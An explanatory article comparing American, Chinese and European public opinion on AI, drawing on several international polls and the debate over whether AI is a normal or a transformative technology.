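# Public opinion on AI in the United States, China and Europe, and the role of culture

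## What does it mean to see AI as transformative or as a normal technology?

In polls, most people in China say they are pleased about artificial intelligence (AI), most Americans say it makes them uneasy, and people in continental Europe are divided or have no settled view.

A person's opinion of AI depends partly on what they think AI is, and specialists disagree about that. Some see it as a normal technology, a powerful tool that will spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did, while people stay in charge of it. Others expect transformative AI, which would change the economy and society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, possibly within years. They usually expect it to come through artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

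### The normal technology thesis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, named the "normal technology" view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal technologies, and reject treating it as "a separate species" with a will and a future of its own. They use the phrase to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future, and to advise how people should treat it. They argue that people can and should keep control of AI as they do of other tools, and that doing so requires neither a scientific breakthrough nor drastic laws.

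The argument rests on a distinction between what they call invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Innovation is turning those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the longer process in which use spreads and habits, workplaces and laws change to suit it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates these stages with AI-assisted coding. Language models are the invention, and a code editor with AI inside it is the product. The early adopters are individuals who build simple apps with it, and if society adapted fully, people might have software that fits each of them personally.

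Each stage can only move so fast, and the pace of the later stages depends little on how capable the models are. Economic history supports this part of the thesis well. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in an article in the IMF's magazine (2025), found that steam power contributed less to growth, and later, than scholars had believed. The gains came only after 1830, because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy. To get the full benefit of electricity, manufacturers had to rebuild their production lines.

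Unlike steam, AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think this has made diffusion slightly faster, but argue that people can have access to a tool without changing how they work. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors reported using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis went from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Those figures are old for a field that moves this quickly, but the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) made much the same case in November 2026, writing in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people take up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

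Narayanan and Kapoor still consider AI important, and have put a good deal of effort into saying so. They concede that "AI as Technology" might have been the better title. They also expect surprises, since the social effects of cars and social media surprised nearly everyone. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". So they disagree with the other camp less about how large the change will eventually be than about how fast it will come and who will steer it.

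### The expectation of transformative AI

Two weeks before the essay appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses human ability. It became the best-known statement of the rival view. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) breaks that view into three linked claims. The first is that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, a loop called recursive self-improvement. The second is that this loop will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning systems far better than the most capable people at virtually every mental task. The third is that the world will change radically soon afterwards, rather than over decades as it did with electricity and the internet. Williams points out that each claim includes both a direction and a speed, so a person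 can accept the direction but doubt the speed.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI will be transformative in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Then AI systems solved a series of famous open problems in mathematics, and he concluded that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years off. He argues that such systems would compress so much progress into a single year that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and conceivably in 2027.

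People who build AI systems often talk this way. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls AI an "alien mind". Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay to argue against almost exactly this image.

Growth rates give an idea of how far apart the camps are. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle discusses three scenarios from the AI company Anthropic, with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. An economy doubles in about 29 years at the lowest rate and in less than five at the highest. Coyle notes that broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, and that the top scenario resembles the pace at which China went from a poor farming country to a high-technology economy.

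### The argument in late 2026

Most economists in this debate no longer doubt AI's capabilities. Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that an explosion in capabilities is already under way. But they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable guess, which would still be enormous for a rich country.

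The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and our economic future"), the Chinese version of an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, explains how both things can be true. Jones compares the economy to a chain, in which the tasks that machines cannot yet do are the weak links. Simple arithmetic shows the force of this. Suppose a report takes ten hours and AI does five of those hours' work in no time. Five hours remain, so the office produces twice as many reports and no more, however brilliant the software. To get ten times as many, AI has to take over nine of the ten hours. Growth therefore stays modest for a long while and may speed up late, when the last links give way; Jones thinks it could then pass 5% a year, against the 2% or so per person that the United States has averaged for 150 years. Jones finds both rapid acceleration and normal technology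 possible over the next 25 to 30 years, and expects something in between. (Anthropic approached him about a job after the article had reached proofs, and he has worked there since the end of June 2026.)

At the AI companies, the question is whether the bottlenecks in AI research itself are disappearing. In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work it had handed to AI, and many readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. Narayanan replied that delegating tasks is several steps short of automating a whole process, and further still from machines that improve themselves without people. He pointed to software, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but the companies still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. In his view, AI will do whatever people can specify as a task, and people will do the work between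 those tasks, which is hard to specify and also keeps them in control.

In November, people who see AI as transformative had new evidence to cite. Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193*. The evaluation group METR had spent three months inside the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research. Partly because of METR's findings, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, put the chance of AI that equals top experts at virtually all mental tasks by the end of 2027 at 35–65%. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had studied only the automation of AI research. Going from there to expertise in everything else may require data that no laboratory can produce through reasoning alone, and METR's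 report does not cover that step.

Tadepalli's objection seems right within its limits, and it identifies where the two camps actually disagree. The mathematics of 2026 shows that invention can move very fast, but not that hospitals, courts and building firms will change at the same pace. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that no new breakthrough should count against their thesis, because it concerns what happens after invention. By that standard, the evidence that moved Patel does not count against them, but the best test of their thesis is evidence about use and growth, which will arrive slowly.

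They did make some predictions about capabilities, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interest. A critic on the forum LessWrong argued in *ai is not normal technology* (2026) that these predictions were already failing. They have also said that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement occurs, and Narayanan now defends the framework with the qualification "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" of that sort.

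The gap has also narrowed from the other side. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher with longer timelines. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%, but they agreed that a serious plan is needed at either probability.

### How large a change, and how good?

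People can accept the same forecast, from either camp, and still disagree about whether the change is welcome. Anthropic's top scenario combines 15.4% growth with unemployment of 12% overall and 18% among people who do mental work. An investor and an office worker could both believe these figures and feel quite differently about the result.

How much change people expect from AI is therefore separate from how good or bad they think that change would be. Four hypothetical people illustrate the combinations.

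| | Expects mostly good effects | Expects mostly bad effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects great change** | A nurse who thinks AI will cure most cancers within ten years | A translator who thinks AI will take her profession and most others |
| **Expects little change** | A shopkeeper who likes the program that drafts his letters and thinks life will otherwise go on as before | A pensioner who thinks chatbots are a fad that makes it harder to reach a human being by telephone |

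A poll about approval can't distinguish people who hope AI will transform the world from people who are content with it as an ordinary technology. High approval in China therefore doesn't by itself show that Chinese respondents expect AGI. Similarly, American unease could come from people who fear a catastrophe or from people who are merely annoyed by AI.

The World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. In *Conditional Values*, Sam Flanders and Melati Nungsari (2026) analyse the answers of 40,960 people in 24 country samples, and interpret the question as asking for a moral and political judgement about technological change. It does not measure how much change people expect. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that the same person often holds both favourable and unfavourable attitudes to AI, so respondents who have to choose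 between "good" and "bad" may be reporting only one of their views.

The word "normal" can cause the same confusion, because in everyday English it can also mean "acceptable". A person may think the pace of AI is ordinary and still want less AI.

### Cultural framing and sociotechnical imaginaries

Some explanations of why people in two countries judge the same technology differently appeal to cultural framing, the shared stories, values and memories through which a society interprets something new. For example, hospitals in two countries might use the same program, with the same error rate, to read chest scans. If older patients in one country remember that electricity, railways and mobile phones each came with better wages, they may see the program as another change for the better. If those in the other remember machines replacing workers at the local factory, they may see it as a first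 step towards a hospital without doctors.

Suppose the government of the first country promises that AI will bring a modern nation with good medicine in every village, and schools, newspapers and much of the public adopt the promise. The country then has what Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim call a sociotechnical imaginary, a widely held and publicly supported picture of a desirable future built on science and technology. Unlike a framing, which can be gloomy or look backwards, an imaginary is a hope backed by institutions. A slogan that only officials repeat does not qualify, so speeches and plans are poor evidence of an imaginary unless there is also evidence that the public shares the picture. Polls alone are not enough either. Flanders and Nungsari warn that a single broad question about AI cannot recover a complete imaginary.

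Experts also frame issues. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) observes that people who are unsure about the present look for historical parallels, and tend to choose ones that ended well, such as the nuclear arms race, which the world survived. His criticism could also apply to the comparison of AI with electricity, which is reassuring and may also be accurate.

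### Two kinds of sample

How well a poll measures these views depends on whom the pollster reached. For a probability sample, researchers draw people or addresses at random, so that nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. They can then estimate how much the result may be off by chance alone, which for a simple random sample of 1,000 people is about three percentage points either way. An online panel is a pool of internet users who have signed up to answer surveys, often for a small reward. Panels are quick and cheap, which makes them attractive for surveys of many countries. Pollsters usually adjust a panel to match the population in age, sex and region, but they can't as easily adjust for people's reasons for joining. Someone who enjoys filling in questionnaires on a phone may well think better of AI than someone who doesn't own a phone. This bias may be slight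 where nearly everyone is online, but it can be serious where many older, poorer or rural people are not.

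## How far apart are American, Chinese and European feelings about AI?

### Excitement, nervousness and benefits

The polling company Ipsos has run the AI Monitor, a survey about AI in many countries, every year since 2022. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) presents the latest edition, for which Ipsos questioned 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April 2026. Respondents say whether they agree with statements about "products and services using artificial intelligence". One statement is that such products make the respondent excited, another is that they make the respondent nervous, and a third is that they "have more benefits than drawbacks".

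In China, 85% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% of Americans and 37% of Germans. But Germans seem less nervous about AI than Americans. In Germany, 41% said that AI products make them nervous, about the same as in China (40%), compared with 64% of Americans a year earlier. Germans are also far less excited than the Chinese, so their low opinion of AI's benefits looks more like a lack of enthusiasm than fear.

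The results that Ipsos (2025) published for the previous spring give a fuller view of Europe. They come from 23,216 adults under 75, all of them internet users, in 30 countries. China was not among the 30. These are the percentages who agreed with each statement:

| | Excited | Nervous | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 38 | 64 | 42 |
| **Britain** | 37 | 61 | 43 |
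| **Germany** | 45 | 46 | 49 |
| **France** | 40 | 50 | 41 |
| **Italy** | 49 | 44 | 53 |
| **Spain** | 45 | 51 | 53 |
| **Poland** | 49 | 40 | 50 |

Excitement varies little among these seven countries, from 37% to 49%. Nervousness varies twice as much, from 40% in Poland to 64% in the United States, so Americans and Britons differ from people on the continent mainly in being more nervous. The nervous outnumber the excited by about 25 percentage points in the United States and Britain, by ten in France and by one in Germany, while in Italy and Poland more people are excited than nervous. The French are much less nervous than Americans but no more convinced of AI's benefits.

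Nervousness about AI is about as uncommon in Germany as in China. In summarizing its 2026 results, Ipsos describes people in Europe and North America as more likely to feel nervous, which may be true on average but doesn't describe Germany well.

The Chinese stand out most for their enthusiasm. Ipsos did collect Chinese answers in 2025 and passed them to Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), China and Indonesia had the highest levels of excitement of all the countries surveyed, and in Indonesia the figure was 80%. The Chinese and the Americans were 47 points apart on benefits in 2026. On nervousness they are only about 24 points apart, if the American figure has held since 2025. (The Chinese respondents in all these surveys are people who answer questionnaires online, and they may well be younger and more urban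 than the country as a whole.)

People respond to each of these statements separately, so they can agree with two that seem to conflict. In Thailand in 2025, 79% were excited and 58% were nervous, so at least 37% were both. In Japan, 46% were excited and 29% were nervous, so at least a quarter were neither. Excitement and nervousness are therefore separate measures, and a country can score high on both or low on both. In 2026, Ipsos found that the two feelings were almost equally common worldwide and that the same people often had both.

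Low agreement can also reflect either disagreement or indecision. In 2025 Americans were split almost evenly on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, with 42% agreeing and 41% disagreeing. In Britain 43% agreed, but only 33% disagreed, and about a quarter took neither side. In Poland 50% agreed and 27% disagreed, and nearly as large a share as in Britain took neither side. Americans seem more likely than Britons or Poles to have made up their minds about AI.

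### Concern against excitement

The Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, asked people to weigh the two feelings against each other, and the result looks much gloomier. For *How People Around the World View AI*, it surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, interviewing those in Europe by telephone. In June it surveyed another 5,023 people in the United States, using a panel it recruits by drawing home addresses at random. Neither survey covered China.

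Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) asked people how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel". They could answer that they were more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. In the United States, 50% were more concerned and 10% more excited. In Germany, 29% were more concerned, 17% more excited and 53% equally both. Britain fell in between, with 39% more concerned, 13% more excited and 46% equally both.

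Pew found that in none of the 25 countries were more than three in ten people mainly excited about AI, while Ipsos found 45% of Germans excited in the same spring. These results can both be right because the surveys asked different questions. Suppose that of 100 people, 25 feel only excitement about AI, 30 feel only worry, 25 feel both about equally, and 20 feel little either way. If they are asked about each feeling separately, as in the Ipsos survey, 50 will say they are excited and 55 that they are nervous. If they have to pick one of Pew's three answers, only 25 will say they are mainly excited, half as many as before, and 30 will say they are mainly concerned. The 25 with mixed feelings will say "equally", and so, probably, will many of the 20 who feel little either way, since no other answer suits them.

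The answer "equally" can thus come from people with strong and conflicting feelings or from people who hardly care. It was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries in *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). Much of the impression that continental Europeans are undecided about AI comes from this answer.

Answers also depend on what the survey asks about. Ipsos asks about products and services, which people may already use and like, while Pew asks about the *increased* use of AI in daily life. Someone who likes having a translation app on their phone may not want more AI in shops, offices and schools.

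In the United States, 64% of people told Ipsos that AI made them nervous, and 50% told Pew that they were mainly concerned about it. In Germany the figures were 46% and 29%. Nervous Germans therefore seem more likely than nervous Americans to have enough excitement to balance the worry, but this is only an indication because the surveys reached different people.

The Ipsos and Pew results are harder to reconcile for Italy. In the Ipsos results, more Italians are excited than nervous, which places them among the more cheerful Europeans. In the Pew results, they are as worried as the Americans, with 50% mainly concerned and 12% mainly excited. The choice of respondents may explain part of this difference. Ipsos interviews internet users under 75, while Pew telephones people of all ages, and Poushter and colleagues found more concern among older people and those who go online less often. In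 Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. But Germany and Poland also have many older people, and their results differ much less between the two surveys. It would be unwise to call Italy either hopeful or worried about AI until someone asks the same Italians both questions.

Differences within a country can be as large as those between countries. In Britain, 47% of women were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 32% of men, a wider gap than the one between Britons and Germans overall. Concern also varies with age in most places, but relatively little in the United States, where worry about AI is common among young people too.

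### Trust in AI

Two further surveys include China and ask about trust. Researchers at the University of Melbourne ran the larger one, with funding from the university and the accounting firm KPMG. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 48,340 people in 47 countries, about a thousand in each, who filled in an online questionnaire between November 2024 and mid-January 2025.

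The researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to an AI system, for instance by relying on its advice or giving it personal data. They asked people how willing they were to trust AI, both in general and for particular uses such as healthcare, and counted everyone who was at least "somewhat willing". In China 68% were willing, which is high, though Nigeria, India and Egypt scored higher. Among the advanced economies trust was highest in Norway, with Spain not far behind at 51%. The figure was 42% in Britain, 41% in the United States and Poland, 40% in Italy, 33% in France and 32% in Germany.

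These results reverse the order of Germany and the United States. Germans are less nervous than Americans in the Ipsos survey and less concerned in the Pew survey, but here they are clearly less willing to trust AI, and only three of the 47 countries score lower than Germany. The same German respondents were more often optimistic about AI than the Americans, so an unusually pessimistic sample does not explain the result. When Gillespie and colleagues rank the countries by optimism, Germany is 31st and France 33rd, while the United States is 40th and Britain 41st.

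The two attitudes are compatible, since a person can expect AI to do a lot of good in medicine and still refuse to give a chatbot their medical records. Because the Melbourne definition of trust includes handing over personal data, it may partly measure how guarded people are about privacy. That would lower the German score for reasons that have little to do with how Germans feel about AI.

More than 80% of the Chinese respondents felt at least moderately optimistic and excited, and 43% felt at least moderately worried, which is close to what Ipsos found in China. Two organisations using different questionnaires have therefore found that around four in ten Chinese respondents have some anxiety about AI, so Chinese opinion is more mixed than it is usually portrayed.

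The public relations firm Edelman asked about trust more directly in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), an online survey of about 1,000 people in each of five countries, conducted in the second half of October 2025. Respondents answered "How much do you trust the below technology?" on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust. It found that 87% of Chinese respondents trust AI, compared with 39% of Germans, 36% of Britons and 32% of Americans. Again, more Germans than Americans trust AI. The result probably differs from Melbourne's because of the wording, since calling a technology trustworthy is a smaller commitment than relying on it.

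Edelman also reports how many people "embrace" the growing use of AI and how many "reject" it. In China 54% embrace it and 10% reject it. The share who embrace it is similar in Germany (16%), the United States (17%) and Britain (18%), while the share who reject it varies a little more, from 42% in Germany to 46% in Britain and 49% in the United States. But these labels are stronger than the answers behind them. People rated their own attitude on a scale from "resistant" and "hesitant" through "comfortable" to "enthusiastic" and "passionate". Edelman counts the hesitant as rejecting AI and leaves the comfortable out of both groups. About half of Americans, nearly six in ten Germans and nine in ten Chinese are at least comfortable with the growing use of AI.

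About a third of Chinese respondents chose "comfortable" on the scale rather than a more positive option. They accept AI but are not excited by it, a distinction that the 87% figure for trust does not show.

Americans and Britons were also more pessimistic than Germans on questions where Edelman asked people to choose between two opposite predictions. On one, 58% of Britons, 54% of Americans, 49% of Germans and 26% of Chinese respondents expected generative AI to leave "people like me" behind rather than bring them real gains. On another, 71% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve most people's working lives rather than harm them, compared with 51% of Germans, 42% of Britons and 40% of Americans.

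In China, between 86% and 88% of every age group trusts AI. In Britain, 59% of people under 35 trust it, compared with only 18% of those aged 55 and over. Among young Americans the share is 40%, which is higher than among older Americans but well below the shares among young Britons and Germans. This fits the small age gap that Pew found in the United States. A national average therefore describes China and the United States fairly well, but not Britain, where young and old disagree.

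The next table compares four of these measures. Concern comes from Pew, willingness to trust from Gillespie and colleagues, and the last two columns from Edelman. A dash means the country was not in the survey.

| | Mainly concerned (%) | Willing to trust AI (%) | Trust AI as a technology (%) | Enthusiastic or passionate about its growing use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | – | 68 | 87 | 54 |
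| **United States** | 50 | 41 | 32 | 17 |
| **Britain** | 39 | 42 | 36 | 18 |
| **Germany** | 29 | 32 | 39 | 16 |
| **France** | 35 | 33 | – | – |
| **Italy** | 50 | 40 | – | – |
| **Spain** | 39 | 51 | – | – |
| **Poland** | 37 | 41 | – | – |

In every survey that includes China, Chinese respondents are far more positive about AI than Americans and Europeans, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. The gap between China and the United States is 27 points on willingness to trust AI, 37 on enthusiasm for its growing use, 47 on its benefits and 55 on trust in AI as a technology. It is smallest on willingness to trust AI, the question that comes closest to asking what people would actually do. Part of the gap has little to do with AI, since Chinese respondents express more trust in general. On Edelman's (2026) index of trust in institutions, China scores 33 points higher than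 the United States (80 to 47).

Americans and continental Europeans are much closer together, and which group is more negative about AI depends on the question and the European country. Americans are more worried than Germans by about 20 points, but the two are nearly level on enthusiasm, and Germans are more negative about relying on AI.

### Changes since 2022

The largest recorded change came between 2022 and 2023. In the 2022 Ipsos survey, before the release of ChatGPT, an average of 39% said that AI products made them nervous. A year later, 52% did, according to the series in Stanford HAI's report. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the list of countries changed somewhat between the surveys, but the Melbourne study found a similar one. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both late 2022 and late 2024, the share of people who were worried about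 AI also rose 13 points, from 49% to 62%. The share willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, even though many more people were using AI at work by then.

Nervousness about AI has barely changed since 2023, even though the models have improved enormously. The American figure was 63% in 2023 and 64% in both of the next two years, while the British figure fell slightly, from 65% to 61%. Ipsos gave its 2026 summary a headline about a "divide" between wonder and worry that "deepens", but acknowledges in the text that attitudes have hardly moved since the jump after ChatGPT.

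Belief in AI's benefits, by contrast, rose between 2022 and 2025, by 12 points in Germany, ten in France, nine in China and five in Britain. Edelman found that trust in AI also rose between November 2023 and October 2025, by ten points in Britain, nine in China and six in Germany. The two-point rise in the United States is small enough to be chance. These increases need not contradict the fall in trust found in the Melbourne study, because its comparison starts before ChatGPT's release and Edelman's starts a year after. Trust may have dropped when people first encountered the new chatbots, then partly recovered as they got used to them.

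French surveys suggest that the drop was quick. In the Melbourne study, the share of French people who felt excited about AI fell from 58% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Ipsos, which asked a different question, already found only 36% excited in 2023, and its figure has risen slightly since. If the two surveys measure roughly the same feeling, most of the fall happened within months of ChatGPT's release.

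In the spring of 2026, the share of Germans who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI fell to 37%, 12 points lower than a year before. It had climbed from 42% in 2023 to 47% in 2024 and 49% in 2025, so the drop erased the whole rise since 2022. The American figure also slipped, from 42% to 38%, but a change of that size can easily be chance. The German drop is too large for that. Even if Ipsos had interviewed only 500 Germans each time, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points.

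It is still a single result from one survey, and apart from chance, a change in the make-up of the panel could have the same effect. Edelman's October 2025 poll, taken between the two Ipsos surveys, found German trust in AI higher than in 2023, so if the change is real, it probably happened quickly and late in that period. The share of Germans who said that AI products make them nervous fell from 46% to 41% between the Ipsos surveys, which suggests that many of those who changed their minds were disappointed in AI or had lost interest in it, rather than afraid of it.

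## How much change do people expect from AI?

### Daily life

Americans are much more nervous about AI than Germans are, but they are no more likely to expect it to change their lives profoundly. In its 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos asked whether people agreed that AI products and services will profoundly change their daily life in the next three to five years. About half agreed in the United States (53%), Germany (55%) and France (50%), compared with 88% in China. The extra American nervousness must therefore come from something other than how much change people expect in their own lives. People in China both expect more change and like the prospect better.

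Respondents seem to use the word "profoundly" freely. Ipsos also asks whether AI products have *already* profoundly changed respondents' daily lives in the past three to five years. In the 2022 survey, an average of 49% agreed, according to the series in Stanford HAI's report. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, so they were presumably thinking of things like film recommendations, translation apps and maps that route drivers around traffic.

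The two statements also allow a rough check on people's forecasts. In 2022, 60% expected a profound change within three to five years, and in 2025, 53% said that one had taken place. The list of countries had changed somewhat and three years is the short end of the range, but by the respondents' own standard most of the expected change seems to have happened on time. That change was obviously not on the scale of the industrial revolution, so someone who sees AI as a normal technology can agree with the Ipsos statement as easily as someone who expects AGI, and the Chinese 88% must include both. Some of what they expect is convenience. In 2025, 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI would help them get things done in less time, compared with 56% worldwide.

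The share of people worldwide who expect profound change from AI rose from 60% to 66% between 2022 and 2023, when nervousness about AI also jumped. The share then hardly changed, reaching 67% in 2025.

For Germany there is a question that separates the size of the change more cleanly from its merits. Bitkom, the association of the German digital industry, had interviewers telephone 1,003 people aged 16 and over in February and March 2026 and ask when AI will noticeably change society, "regardless of whether negatively or positively". Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) gives these answers, in per cent, beside those of the year before:

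| When will AI noticeably change society? | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **It already does** | 32 | 42 |
| **In the next year** | 11 | 11 |
| **In two to five years** | 24 | 23 |
| **In six to ten years** | 14 | 11 |
| **In ten years at the earliest** | 16 | 6 |
| **Never** | 1 | 2 |
| **Don't know or no answer** | 3 | 5 |

Bitkom adds up the first three rows and reports that 76% of Germans expect noticeable change within five years, nine points more than in 2025. All of that increase is in the first row. The share who think the change is still to come, but within five years, hardly moved, from 35% to 34%. Germans seem to have revised their view of the present more than of the future, probably because more of them now run into AI at work or on their phones.

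In Germany, 76% of people expect AI to change society "noticeably", but only 55% expect the "profound" change that Ipsos asks about, perhaps because "noticeably" is a lower bar. Self-service tills have also changed society noticeably, so Narayanan could agree that AI already does without giving up any part of his thesis. The German figures rule out only the view that AI is a fad, which almost nobody holds.

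### Jobs and the economy

Ipsos asks people with jobs how likely AI is to replace their current job within five years. In China, the share who thought it likely rose from 43% in 2025 to 52% in 2026, which is probably too much to be chance. In the 2025 figures that Stanford HAI reproduces, 37% of workers worldwide thought replacement likely (11% "very likely" and 26% "somewhat likely"). But 77% of Chinese respondents in 2026 also expected AI to help the national economy.

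If Chinese workers are about as hopeful for the economy as other respondents, at least 29% of them expect both to be replaced and the economy to improve, since 52% and 77% add up to 129%. A bookkeeper in a furniture factory might think that software will do the accounts by 2030, but that the factory will sell more furniture and need her in the sales office. A colleague might think that the factory will prosper and that he will be out of work for good. Both would say yes to both questions. Machines have often changed work in the way the bookkeeper expects. Her colleague's expectation is closer to Anthropic's most extreme scenario, which combines very fast growth with 12% unemployment. Ipsos doesn't ask people what they think they will do after being replaced, so we can't tell from its figures how many Chinese workers hold each view. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* warns that hope and fear are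 hard for outsiders to tell apart among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

Taken literally, the 52% who think AI will probably replace them at work within five years are making a bolder forecast than the 88% who expect profound change in daily life. Even if only half of the workers who expect to be replaced are right, AI would take over about a quarter of the surveyed workers' jobs in five years. Neither steam nor electricity replaced workers that quickly. This may be the closest thing to a belief in transformative AI that any large Chinese survey has found. Some respondents probably meant something milder, such as that AI will take over their current duties but they will still be employed.

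The pattern is nearly reversed in the West, where people expect AI to destroy jobs but mostly not their own. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* covers a survey of nine countries from August 2025. In each country, the most common answer (45–66%) was that AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, with the highest share in Britain and Australia. Only 6–14% expected a net gain. Yet only 16–27% of workers were worried about their current job. In the Bitkom survey, 23% of German workers thought an AI could largely replace them, and 29% thought it could replace their boss.

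These Western answers are compatible. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs and created none, the country would lose a great many jobs, but nine in ten workers would keep theirs. The comparison with China is looser, because worrying about replacement is different from expecting it. Someone two years from retirement, for example, may expect to be replaced without worrying about it. But the Chinese figure for replacement is more than twice the German one, even though Ipsos asked whether it was likely within five years, while Bitkom asked only whether it was possible and set no time limit. The difference is hard to explain by wording alone, although the Chinese respondents came from an online panel and the Germans from a telephone sample.

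Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on employment in general. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. 71% said fewer, up from 64% in August 2024, and 5% said more. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that a slight majority think AI is developing faster than they had expected. Ipsos' *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025), which covers 30 countries but not China, asked online respondents whether AI would lead to many job losses in their country. Between 2024 and 2025 the share who thought so rose by nine points in Britain and Poland and by eight in the United States and France, but by only one in Germany.

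By contrast, YouGov (2025) found that the share of American workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. About 35% were concerned that they might lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, the same as in 2023. People may judge the national outlook by the news and their own industry by what they see at work, where little had changed by mid-2025.

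The Pew question gives little indication of how large a change people expect, because "fewer jobs" after 20 years could mean 2% fewer or 60% fewer. Steam and electricity eliminated many occupations, but total employment kept growing. People who expect a lasting net loss of jobs therefore expect a different kind of change from AI, whether or not they have made that comparison.

British researchers asked about more drastic outcomes. In April 2026 Opinium surveyed 2,000 members of the public for King's College London, and 57% believed that AI would lead to widespread unemployment (Horton, 2026, *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption*). *AI and the future of work* (Duffy, Simperl and Cohen, 2026) reports that half of the public thought the impact would be worse than a normal recession, and one in five expected civil unrest. Nearly six in ten agreed with a prediction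 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

The last of these results is the weakest evidence because it comes from asking people whether they agree with an expert's statement, and people tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content (acquiescence). People can also agree that something *could* happen without expecting it. The comparison with a recession is more informative because people remember recessions. Those who expect something worse are thinking of a serious economic shock, though such a shock may be temporary, unlike the changes brought by the industrial revolution. There is no comparable figure on mass unemployment for China. The closest evidence is a 2025 Ipsos question about whether AI would improve the job market, on which Chinese respondents were among the most hopeful of those surveyed.

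### AGI and superintelligence

Few pollsters ask the public when AGI will arrive, and those who have asked got very different answers. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Respondents first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.

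If their answers are taken at face value, half of American adults have timelines about as short as Patel's, or shorter, but there is reason to doubt that they hold them firmly. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the American public how much of the country's working time generative AI would assist by 2030, their estimate was 10%, according to Stanford HAI. Many people may have no settled view about superhuman AI, and it may seem closer to them when they have just read a description of it. This is more likely than that superhuman AI will exist in 2030 and hardly anyone will be using it, which would be an extreme version of Narayanan and Kapoor's point that diffusion lags behind invention.

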